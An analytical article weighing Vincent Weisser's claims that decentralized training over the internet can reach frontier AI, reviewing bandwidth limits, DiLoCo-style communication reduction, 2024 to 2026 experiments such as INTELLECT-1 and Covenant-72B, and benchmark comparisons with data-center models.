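# Can decentralized training reach the frontier? Vincent Weisser's projections and the skeptics

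## What Weisser claims, and what "reaching the frontier" means

Decentralized training builds one AI model on machines that are in many places, have many owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. Most large models are instead built in data centers controlled by a single company. Vincent Weisser, a German-American entrepreneur, has argued since 2024 that decentralized training can work at scale and could lead to openly owned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He is co-founder and chief executive of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that launched in 2023, according to Deep Tech Week's *Vincent Weisser*. The company runs a marketplace for renting AI chips, sells tools for adapting models, and publishes its own open models under the name INTELLECT. Johannes Hagemann, the other co-founder, usually explains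 the engineering and is the more cautious of the two.

### Why training usually happens in one building

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. In the basic case, the model processes a batch of text and predicts what comes next. Software then works backwards from the errors to compute the gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change and in which direction. The computer applies these changes and starts on the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

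One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers make many copies of the model, give each copy different text, and combine all the gradients before the next step begins. In *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a podcast interview with Weisser and Hagemann released on 5 February 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's host Nathan Labenz noted that a model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of 100 billion numbers, and that every copy produces a new gradient at every step. At two bytes per number, that is 200 gigabytes per copy. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries it in 16 seconds, but a one-gigabit internet connection needs about 27 minutes. Methods that put different parts of the model on different chips need even more bandwidth. Developers therefore usually put thousands of chips in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

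Training also comes in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Post-training is any later training of that base model, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning (RL), where the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model based on the scores. The two stages put very different loads on a network.

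In a decentralized run, each participant contributes a node, which is one machine or a small cluster. In the simplest setup, every node stores a complete copy of the model, its gradient, and running records that take up more memory than the model. Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution that when Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, its first large decentralized model, in 2024, one node could fit a model of at most about 10 billion parameters.

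Large companies have their own reasons to spread a training run over several sites. Hagemann gave the example of electricity. Nobody could build a 10-gigawatt cluster at the time, so he expected the big labs to use several sites of around 500 megawatts instead. This is called multi-datacenter training, and it differs from decentralized training because one company controls all the sites and dedicated fiber connects them.

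### Possible, as large, or as good

A claim that decentralized training can reach the frontier might mean several things, because people use "the frontier" for both the most capable models at a given date and the amount of compute used to train them. That compute is usually measured in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

"Reaching the frontier" might mean only that large training runs over the internet are technically possible, which depends on algorithms and bandwidth. It might mean that such runs can match frontier compute, which depends on how many chips people will contribute and for how long. Or it might mean that the resulting models can match the capabilities of frontier models, which depends on data, research skill and the choice of base model as well as on compute.

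Success on one of these does not imply success on the others. A network could successfully train a 10-billion-parameter model and still have only a tiny fraction of a leading lab's chips. It could also produce a strong model with little compute of its own, by post-training a base model that a company had already pre-trained at great expense in an ordinary data center. Much of Weisser's later optimism rests on this last possibility, which is easily mistaken for a claim about matching the labs' compute.

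### From surplus chips to reasoning models

Weisser's argument for decentralized training began with a shortage of compute. Prime Intellect (2024) announced on 22 April 2024 that it would "aggregate global compute" and let researchers train models together across clusters. The next day, Rowe (2024) reported that the company aimed to pool surplus computing power for people without an industrial data center, with contributors sharing ownership of the models. Asked why the time was right, Weisser pointed to Gemini, which he said Google had been unable to train in one centralized cluster. "There's not enough compute in one place," he said. On this view, building advanced models required pooling the world's spare chips, which was also the cheap way to do it.

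By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview, the argument had changed, largely because the Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released R1, an open model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Labenz said decentralized training had achieved 10 billion parameters and had a visible path to 100 billion, but no clear path to a trillion. Weisser did not dispute this, but replied that the path to AGI might not require ever larger models, and that scaling up R1's kind of training might get there without trillions of active parameters. "I think we're largely on track to solve decentralized training," he added, though he said it would always involve some trade-offs.

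The word "active" matters in that answer. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but does much less to reduce the memory a node needs if it has to store the whole model for training.

Weisser's most concrete claim about feasibility concerns RL. He told The Cognitive Revolution that reasoning models were, almost by coincidence, "perfectly set up for decentralized training". Most of the computing, he said, goes into generating answers, which machines can do separately and with little communication. Hagemann agreed, though he noted that DeepSeek had not published details of its infrastructure. He estimated from other teams' RL work that each update to the model takes minutes of answer generation, possibly hours. If that is right, RL loosens the bandwidth constraint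 for post-training, but someone still has to supply the base model.

He also said that open models had already caught up with closed ones, that R1 had "closed the gap", and that OpenAI's lead of a year or two was gone. Labenz disagreed. He thought the lead was down to months, but he would still choose OpenAI's o1 over R1 if he could have only one, and OpenAI's o3 was on its way. Even if Weisser was right about the gap, R1 is poor evidence for decentralized training. DeepSeek is a company with its own data centers, and earlier in the same conversation Weisser had repeated a report that it owned more than 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. R1 showed that a model with public weights could come close to the best, but its training didn't involve volunteers or slow connections.

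### Hagemann's limits

In the same interview, Hagemann listed the remaining obstacles. INTELLECT-1 relied on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind in which each node trains alone for many steps and then shares only its accumulated change to the model. Prime Intellect had found that DiLoCo scaled well to about 16 workers, each a node or group of machines training its own copy. With more workers, it still functioned but wasted more computing, because combining many separately trained copies blurs what each has learned. Hagemann said a properly distributed run would need hundreds or thousands of workers.

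Training a model of 100 billion parameters also still required too much communication. He volunteered that the evidence from INTELLECT-1 was incomplete, because the company could not afford to train the same model again conventionally and so had no baseline for measuring what was lost by decentralizing.

Memory was another constraint. Hagemann expected that moving some of the training records from the AI chips to a node's ordinary memory would let a 100-billion-parameter model fit on one node. A model of R1's size would still not fit. He was "a bit bearish" about the obvious alternative, splitting one model across several nodes. Nodes that hold different layers of a model must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and those results grow with the length of the text in progress, which is very long for reasoning models. This is in tension with Weisser's enthusiasm, because the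 shift to reasoning models that makes RL attractive for a scattered network also makes it harder for that network to train a model too big for a single node.

These were limits as of early 2025, and Hagemann presented them as problems the company was working on. Still, they qualify Weisser's phrase "largely on track," which described a direction. The tested range Hagemann described stopped well short of R1.

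### Does the labs' interest prove the point?

Weisser pointed out more than once that the big labs also want to train across long distances. In 2024 he gave Gemini as an example. In the 2025 interview he said that OpenAI, Google and others were working on the problem, that several labs had contacted Prime Intellect about it, and that people had not yet appreciated this.

The point is fair but limited. If Google and OpenAI spread a run over several sites, then training does not have to happen in one building, and some of the engineering is useful to everyone. For example, Hagemann said that in a cluster of 100,000 chips a node will fail every couple of hours or sooner, so the labs need software that keeps running when a machine drops out, as does a network of machines owned by strangers.

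But the labs' ability to train across data centers doesn't show that independent contributors can train over the internet, because the labs avoid the problems that make decentralized training hard. Hagemann put the links between the labs' data centers at 40 to 100 gigabits per second or more, "which we obviously don't have right now", and Weisser acknowledged that this made the labs' setting somewhat different. A lab also owns its machines, so it knows how many it will have next month and doesn't have to worry that one of them is returning faked work, as Prime Intellect does. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with Weisser, lists checking untrusted contributors among the things that model was meant to prove. It is much safer to infer the reverse, that if independent contributors can train a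 large model over the internet, a lab with private fiber surely can too.

### Weisser's position in 2025 and 2026

In that May 2025 interview Weisser again gave RL as the reason distributed training had become viable. He expected both distributed training and the giant clusters to grow, and did not predict that the first would replace the second. He was also more cautious about open models than in February. According to TBPN Digest, he thought DeepSeek's next model, R2, would probably fall short of the best from Google and OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the gap having already closed.

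By December 2025 Weisser's emphasis had shifted again. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview that month about the release of INTELLECT-3, he argued that post-training with RL was becoming the main source of new capability across the industry. He said a company could spend a few hundred thousand dollars adapting a model to beat the general-purpose frontier models at one particular task. That may well be true, but it is a narrower achievement than matching those models across tasks, and it doesn't require decentralized training.

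The 2026 statements are mostly about control. Weisser told Gabriele (2026), who hosts a podcast for the newsletter The Generalist, that "One superintelligence is much less safe than infinite superintelligence" because he saw a monoculture as dangerous. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, he also argues that open weights mean little while a handful of companies control the means of improving them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its users still depend on those companies for the next version. In July 2026 Prime Intellect made a matching commercial argument that pre-training had concentrated frontier AI in a few labs, and that "RL breaks that open" by letting other companies train models on their own products.

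This is a stronger argument about who holds power over AI than the 2024 claim, and it withstands most objections about bandwidth. But it is no longer much of an argument about decentralized training. A business that rents a single cluster and post-trains an open model there gains the control Weisser wants it to have without sending any of the work over a slow connection.

Weisser gave a direction for decentralized training but no year. In February 2025 he thought superintelligence was on track for "probably the next decade", but he was talking about AI in general. His clearest dated forecast comes from a 2026 conference panel, *Local Models* (Abdallah, Weisser and colleagues, 2026), where the speakers made predictions for the same event a year later. Weisser expected open models to stay close to the frontier until then, and perhaps to narrow the gap if progress on closed models slowed. He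 also thought that a phone or laptop might run a model as capable as Anthropic's Opus within a year or two. Both forecasts are about open models, regardless of who trains them or where.

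## Can a large model be trained over ordinary internet connections?

The standard method can't train a large model over ordinary internet connections. A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how far short it falls. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, doubts that decentralized training will reach the frontier, but bandwidth isn't its main reason.

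Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years on nodes with 60-megabit-per-second (Mbps) links, a typical household upload speed, if every node sent and received 32 bits per parameter at every update. Each exchange would total about 43 trillion bits and take roughly 8 days, and the run would need about 235,000 updates to process 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. A node that had to finish each exchange within ten minutes could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

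### Cutting the traffic

The simplest remedy is to communicate less often, as DiLoCo does. Each node trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, subtracts the result from the shared model it started with, and sends the difference, called a pseudo-gradient. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the average, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model before the next round. With 100 steps per round, the nodes communicate a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. The two methods aren't equivalent, because DiLoCo's copies diverge during each round, but Epoch reports that DiLoCo has worked with as many as 500 steps per round with only a small loss of performance.

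Nodes can also send less precise numbers. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts each message by a factor of four, so 100 solo steps and 8-bit numbers together cut the traffic 400-fold. This combination was enough to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, but the 671-billion-parameter run would still take about 12 years.

A third saving comes from sending only the largest changes. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined this with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. At the end of each round, every node does the following:

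1. change = old shared model − model after the solo steps
2. total = 0.95 × leftover from last round + change
3. message = the largest entries of total, rounded to 2 bits each
4. new leftover = total − message

The nodes then compute: new shared model = old shared model − step size × average of all messages.

Carrying the unsent part of an update into the next round is called error feedback. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in each of two successive rounds, and the first change isn't sent. The node keeps 95% of that change and adds the new one, which gives 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, so it is now more likely to send the update. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent eventually.

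Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes and 15 solo steps. In ordinary training, each node sent about 1 gigabyte 2,445 times. With SparseLoCo, each node sent 17 megabytes 163 times, nearly 900 times less in total. SparseLoCo's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo with 8-bit messages. Surprisingly, SparseLoCo produced a better model than DiLoCo while sending less, probably because the leftover serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum.

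*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo over real internet connections, with 30 solo steps and messages compressed more than 146-fold. Multiplied together, these savings would cut Epoch's 5,000 years to a little over one. But that calculation ignores how each node's downloads can grow with the number of nodes. In ordinary averaging, nodes can combine updates as they pass them along, so the load on each node hardly depends on how many there are. Sparse messages are harder to combine this way because each node picks different entries. In Covenant-72B, every node downloaded every accepted message, which is manageable with the run's maximum of 20 per round but much less so with thousands.

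The last technique overlaps communication with computation. In basic DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at staggered times while training continues (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Each node merges the averaged fragment a few steps late. Staggering lowers the peak load on the link, and the short delay has little effect on quality.

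### The cost of adding nodes

DiLoCo gets less efficient as nodes join, which is its most worrying drawback for a network that hopes to attract thousands of contributors. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this at Google in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight nodes, tuning each setup separately. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo on eight nodes gave a loss 1.1% higher than ordinary training.

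Epoch converted the losses into compute. On its reading, going from one node to eight costs as much as losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a similar answer:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here N is the number of parameters and M is the number of nodes. Raising M from 1 to 8 increases the predicted loss by 2.4%. Offsetting that increase requires a model about 28% larger, which takes about 1.6 times the compute because the amount of training text grows with the model.

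Epoch then extends the penalty to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of six, which matches applying the 1.5 again for every further eightfold increase in nodes. The fitted formula, extended the same way, gives nearly nine. Neither number deserves much confidence, because the experiments stopped at eight nodes, and Epoch presents its own figure as a naive extrapolation. Hagemann found that DiLoCo wasted more computing beyond about 16 workers, which is a reason to suspect that the true penalty is higher.

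The gap in loss between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrank as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight nodes, it fell steadily from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With two nodes, DiLoCo slightly beat ordinary training at 2.4 billion. An estimate of the penalty based only on the number of nodes misses this effect, which matters because a frontier model would be far larger. It isn't clear how far the improvement continues, though. At 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues tested at most four nodes, and the four-node gap was about 0.3%, the same as at 2.4 billion.

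### Two experiments from 2026

Pluralis Research, a decentralized training company, got less encouraging results. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep nodes from waiting for one another. Their method averages across all nodes in the background during the next round of solo steps, and random pairs of nodes also compare their latest changes before continuing. The nodes' copies of the model stay close but never agree exactly.

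They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight data-center chips and simulated how slower links would affect training speed. With 100 solo steps at 200 Mbps, DiLoCo kept the chips busy 53% of the time. Background averaging alone raised this to 100%, while the full method, which adds the pairwise step, reached 66%. At 100 Mbps, the full method kept the chips busy 36% of the time, no better than DiLoCo, because the background exchange no longer finished in time. The faster methods also produced somewhat worse models. After 10 billion tokens, ordinary training had reached a perplexity (loss on a different scale, where lower is also better) of 17.5, DiLoCo 18.7, the full method 18.8 and background averaging alone 19.4.

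In the same experiments, DiLoCo's perplexity was 6% worse than ordinary training's with eight nodes and 16% worse with sixteen. Taking more solo steps also did more damage in larger models. Going from 100 to 1,000 solo steps made little difference at 160 million parameters, but raised perplexity from 18.7 to 28.2 at 1.5 billion. Charles and colleagues had instead found that larger models tolerate infrequent communication better. Tuning may explain part of the conflict, because Charles and colleagues adjusted how far the shared model moves each round to suit the number of nodes and solo steps, whereas Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept one setting throughout. If so, DiLoCo can work well, but it will be hard to keep well tuned on a network whose membership changes from hour to hour.

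*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over real but private long-distance links, which connected Google's own sites at 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In this version, a central synchronizer merges updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them and doesn't wait for the rest, so a failure stops only one group. In tests with eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the quality of ordinary training, even with frequent simulated chip failures.

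That is good evidence that loosely connected training doesn't have to produce a worse model. It is weaker evidence about home connections, because the slowest of Google's links was still more than 30 times faster than 60 Mbps. The most striking comparison in Google's announcement, that eight data centers would need 0.84 Gbps instead of the 198 Gbps needed for ordinary training, comes from a simulation.

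### Splitting one model across several nodes

All of these methods require each node to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism, which Hagemann was bearish about, splits the model's layers between nodes, so smaller machines can take part. During training, the nodes pass intermediate results, called activations, forward through the layers and send corrections back the same way. Larger models can also give the network more time to transfer this data. Epoch cites earlier research showing that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between nodes but quadruples the computation.

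Hagemann objected, correctly, that activations grow with the length of the text. In a model whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, as in Covenant-72B, each token produces about 16 kilobytes at every boundary between nodes. A 32,000-token text produces half a gigabyte, which takes 70 seconds to send at 60 Mbps. Pluralis has a partial solution. According to Epoch, it constrains the activations so that nodes can send them in a form up to 100 times smaller, which would cut the 70 seconds to under one, and it has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. In training, computation also grows with the length of the text, so long texts don't by themselves make the network more of a bottleneck. Generating answers is harder because each new token has to pass through every node before the next can begin, and smaller messages don't shorten the delay on each hop.

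Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, combined pipelines with DiLoCo to train a model of 107 billion parameters, far larger than in the other controlled experiments. They used 160 chips and limited the connections to 1 Gbps with software. The method processed 3,728 tokens per second, against 10 for ordinary training on the same network. However, the limit applied to traffic between copies of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a pipeline works over slow links, which is what Hagemann doubted. The run lasted only 4,000 steps and ended with a loss of 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training. That difference is nearly 8%, several times the gap that Charles and colleagues measured, though the paper describes it as negligible. At 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take over eight years.

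It is also an open question whether pipelines can ever reduce communication in the way DiLoCo does (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). A node with a full copy of the model can work alone for half an hour, but a node with only the middle layers can't start until it receives activations from the earlier layers.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

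Reinforcement learning avoids much of this trouble, which is Weisser's best technical argument. A contributor who writes answers only has to download the current model, work through a set of problems and send back text. Even a 32,000-token answer is about 130 kilobytes, whereas an 8-bit pseudo-gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model is 32 gigabytes. A smaller group of machines, which can all be in one place, then uses the scored answers to update the model.

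In asynchronous RL, contributors keep working with an old version of the model while the new one downloads, so they don't lose time waiting after each update. Epoch says the old version is usually two to five updates behind. Much of the work can also be distributed. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. Kryś and colleagues also conclude that post-training is particularly well suited to slow networks.

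Weisser's phrase "perfectly set up" still goes a little too far, because contributors have to download the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes. Downloading it takes about 17 minutes at 500 Mbps, which fits Hagemann's estimate that writing the answers for each update takes minutes or hours, but at 60 Mbps it takes well over two hours. A 671-billion-parameter model would take six hours even on the faster connection, and each contributor would need enough memory to run it.

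### What dedicated fiber makes possible

Epoch is much more confident about companies that build their own networks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with spare capacity. The sites would exchange updates after every batch. Training a model of 72 trillion parameters this way would take 4,800 kilometers of fiber carrying 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the speed of a 60 Mbps link. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

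This is multi-datacenter training, and it works because the company can buy enough bandwidth. According to the same study, a 10 Gbps business internet connection could exchange updates in under a second for a model of only about 560 million parameters.

### Is bandwidth the limit?

After reviewing more than 100 papers, Epoch's analyst was "optimistic bandwidth won't limit the scale of decentralized training anytime soon". The analyst argued that sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. With a matching increase in training text, that model would use 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute.

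That works out to a model of 160 billion parameters trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch was writing, used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so this route falls short by a factor of about 30. Developers would have to close that gap with heavier compression or longer solo stretches. Heavier compression looks possible, since Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the changes where Epoch assumes 25%. But developers would need a lot of it. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, a 671-billion-parameter model with 300 solo steps still needed 1.7 Gbps to keep its chips busy half the time.

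Epoch acknowledges that developers have not tried many of these techniques at scale or in combination with one another. The experiments so far each cover a different part of the problem:

| Experiment | Largest model | Most nodes | Slow links | Compared with ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 8 | Simulated | Yes |
| Sarfi and colleagues | 2 billion | 32 | None; they counted the data sent | Yes |
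| Qi and colleagues | 107 billion | 20 | Limited by software | Yes, for 4,000 steps |
| Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 16 | Simulated | Yes |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 4 sites | Real, private | On speed |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 20 | Real, public internet | No matched run |

Nobody has trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters across hundreds of nodes on household connections. Epoch's optimism is reasonable for runs somewhat larger than today's, with a few dozen well-equipped nodes. For thousands of nodes, that optimism depends on penalties that no one has measured and that may not simply multiply. Compression and long stretches of training without synchronizing both let the copies of the model drift apart, and each could worsen the other's effect.

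## How the decentralized models compare with frontier models

Covenant-72B, the best model pre-trained over the internet, performs about as well as open models of its size from 2023 and 2024. Prime Intellect has released stronger models since INTELLECT-1, but it built INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 on models that other companies had pre-trained, and it trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

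INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens in late 2024. Thirty companies and individuals supplied machines on three continents, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Prime Intellect approved everyone who took part. At most 14 machines ran at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent one to seven minutes combining their results. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the machines were on several continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

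The connections were good, at 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps, and the group of machines was stable, with a new one joining only every few days. The others stopped training for 30 to 60 minutes while the new machine downloaded the model. That is tolerable with 14 machines, but it wouldn't work in a network where people join and leave every hour.

Epoch AI used the developers' reported test results to place INTELLECT-1 on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. INTELLECT-1 scored about 98, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with less than a sixth as many parameters. The Qwen model was released around the same time and took a similar amount of compute to train, so INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as expected for its compute. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model specializes in code, but it suggests that decentralization itself didn't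 hurt performance much.

Lidin and colleagues later ran INTELLECT-1 and several other models through the same seven multiple-choice tests. The best known is MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects and has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table's compute figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per training token.

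| Model | Where trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Average of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data center | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

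INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests. Meta had released LLaMA-2-7B 16 months earlier, though it had trained the model with about 40% more compute.

Consilience scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on every test and no better than guessing on MMLU, even though it used nearly five times the compute. Nous Research, another decentralized training company, pre-trained this 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens over its Psyche network, again with approved participants. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the project's first run and describe the project as ongoing, so this may not be the best that Nous can do. The run also used different data and a different training method from INTELLECT-1, either of which could explain its lower scores.

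### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the strongest test of decentralized pre-training so far. Covenant AI pre-trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes, and published it in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, so the run took about 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

Anyone with the hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-center hardware that a hobbyist probably wouldn't have. The connection needed was 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up, which a good home fiber line can provide. At those speeds, participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so communication took up about 5.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues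 estimated that INTELLECT-1 spent about 18% of its time communicating, with a model one-seventh the size.

People describe the run as having about 20 participants or more than 70, depending on whether they count participants per round or over the whole run. The system accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round, and the average was 16.9. About 24 were submitting work at any one time, so a replacement was usually available when someone dropped out. At least 70 different participant IDs contributed in total, but the true number of participants could be higher because an ID can change hands.

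Although entry was open, the developers realized partway through the run that they had too few participants to reach the target number of tokens on the original schedule. They extended the schedule by holding the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) constant for 13,500 steps. At the average turnout, the run would have needed about 5,500 rounds, or around 80 days.

Covenant-72B beats LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, by 67.1 to 65.6, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It trails on the other five tests, with the largest gap, 5.4 points, on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. It beats LLM360 K2 on three tests and trails on four. These results are respectable, since Covenant-72B used a little less compute than K2 and not much more than half as much as LLaMA-2-70B.

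It is harder to tell what these results show about decentralization, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, and each team used its own data and recipe. Lidin and colleagues think these differences, rather than the slow network, explain most of the tests Covenant-72B lost. That is plausible, but the same differences could explain the tests it won. Covenant-72B's team used a newer collection of filtered web text and finished training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included instructions, code and mathematics. This phase slightly lowered scores on some of the easier tests and raised them on harder ones. As with INTELLECT-1, there is no matching data-center run to settle the question.

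Covenant AI also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens. It follows instructions much better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5 on the IFEval test) and does better on competition mathematics (26.3 against 19.1). But it scores about 15 points lower on both grade-school word problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

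In *Import AI 409*, published in April 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who has followed decentralized training for years in the newsletter, predicted a decentralized run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Epoch AI reported on 29 December that Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter run was still under way. Clark was therefore right if the run only had to start by then, and a little early if it had to finish. He counted the start himself, having treated the launch of INTELLECT-2 as confirming an earlier forecast of a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025.

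### A model from consumer chips

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized pre-training run finished by December 2026. A later run from Pluralis Research was much smaller, but closer to the popular picture of volunteers pooling their own computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Anyone could join, though Pluralis also ran a few nodes itself.

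Pluralis split the model's layers between nodes, the approach that Hagemann had been pessimistic about. Machines kept failing or leaving, but the training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. So this run is better evidence than INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B that decentralization doesn't have to damage the model, at least at this size.

However, the run used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's compute. At the same rate, Pluralis's network would need about two years to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

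### INTELLECT-2: improving an existing model

Prime Intellect decentralized only part of the reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-2. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could already reason at length. Contributors only generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, while trusted central machines checked the answers and trained the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

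This made it much easier to take part. Anyone could join if their machine passed automatic hardware and network checks, and consumer chips were good enough. Early in the training run, Clark counted 18 contributors, in America, Australia and northern Europe, while Epoch AI puts the network at more than 800 nodes. The two figures are compatible because one contributor can operate many nodes and training continued for weeks after Clark wrote.

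Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, which they considered the best reasoning model of its size. They credit changes to the training recipe and the selection of problems as well as the network. This supports Weisser's claim about RL, because it shows that strangers' machines can supply useful training data for an already strong model. But Alibaba had already pre-trained QwQ-32B and put it through a first round of reasoning training.

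### INTELLECT-3: one cluster

INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, is Prime Intellect's best-known model. The company trained it on a single cluster, so it is not an example of decentralized training, though it is easily mistaken for one. It has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. According to *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then fine-tuned it on worked examples and used RL. The two stages ran on 512 H200 chips over two months.

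The fairest comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model. The table also includes two larger open models, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
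| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version by 1 to 8 points on every test. That is impressive for a small company and supports Weisser's argument that outsiders can improve open models for themselves. But GLM-4.6 beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 beat it on four. Senghaas and colleagues write that INTELLECT-3 outperforms "many larger frontier models", but they compared it only with open-weight models, so their results don't show how far it was from the best closed models of that month.

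None of this is evidence for decentralized training. Z.ai did the pre-training, and Prime Intellect's chips were in one place with fast connections between them. Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, gave no reason for using a single cluster. It presented the model as a demonstration of tools that other companies could use to post-train their own models.

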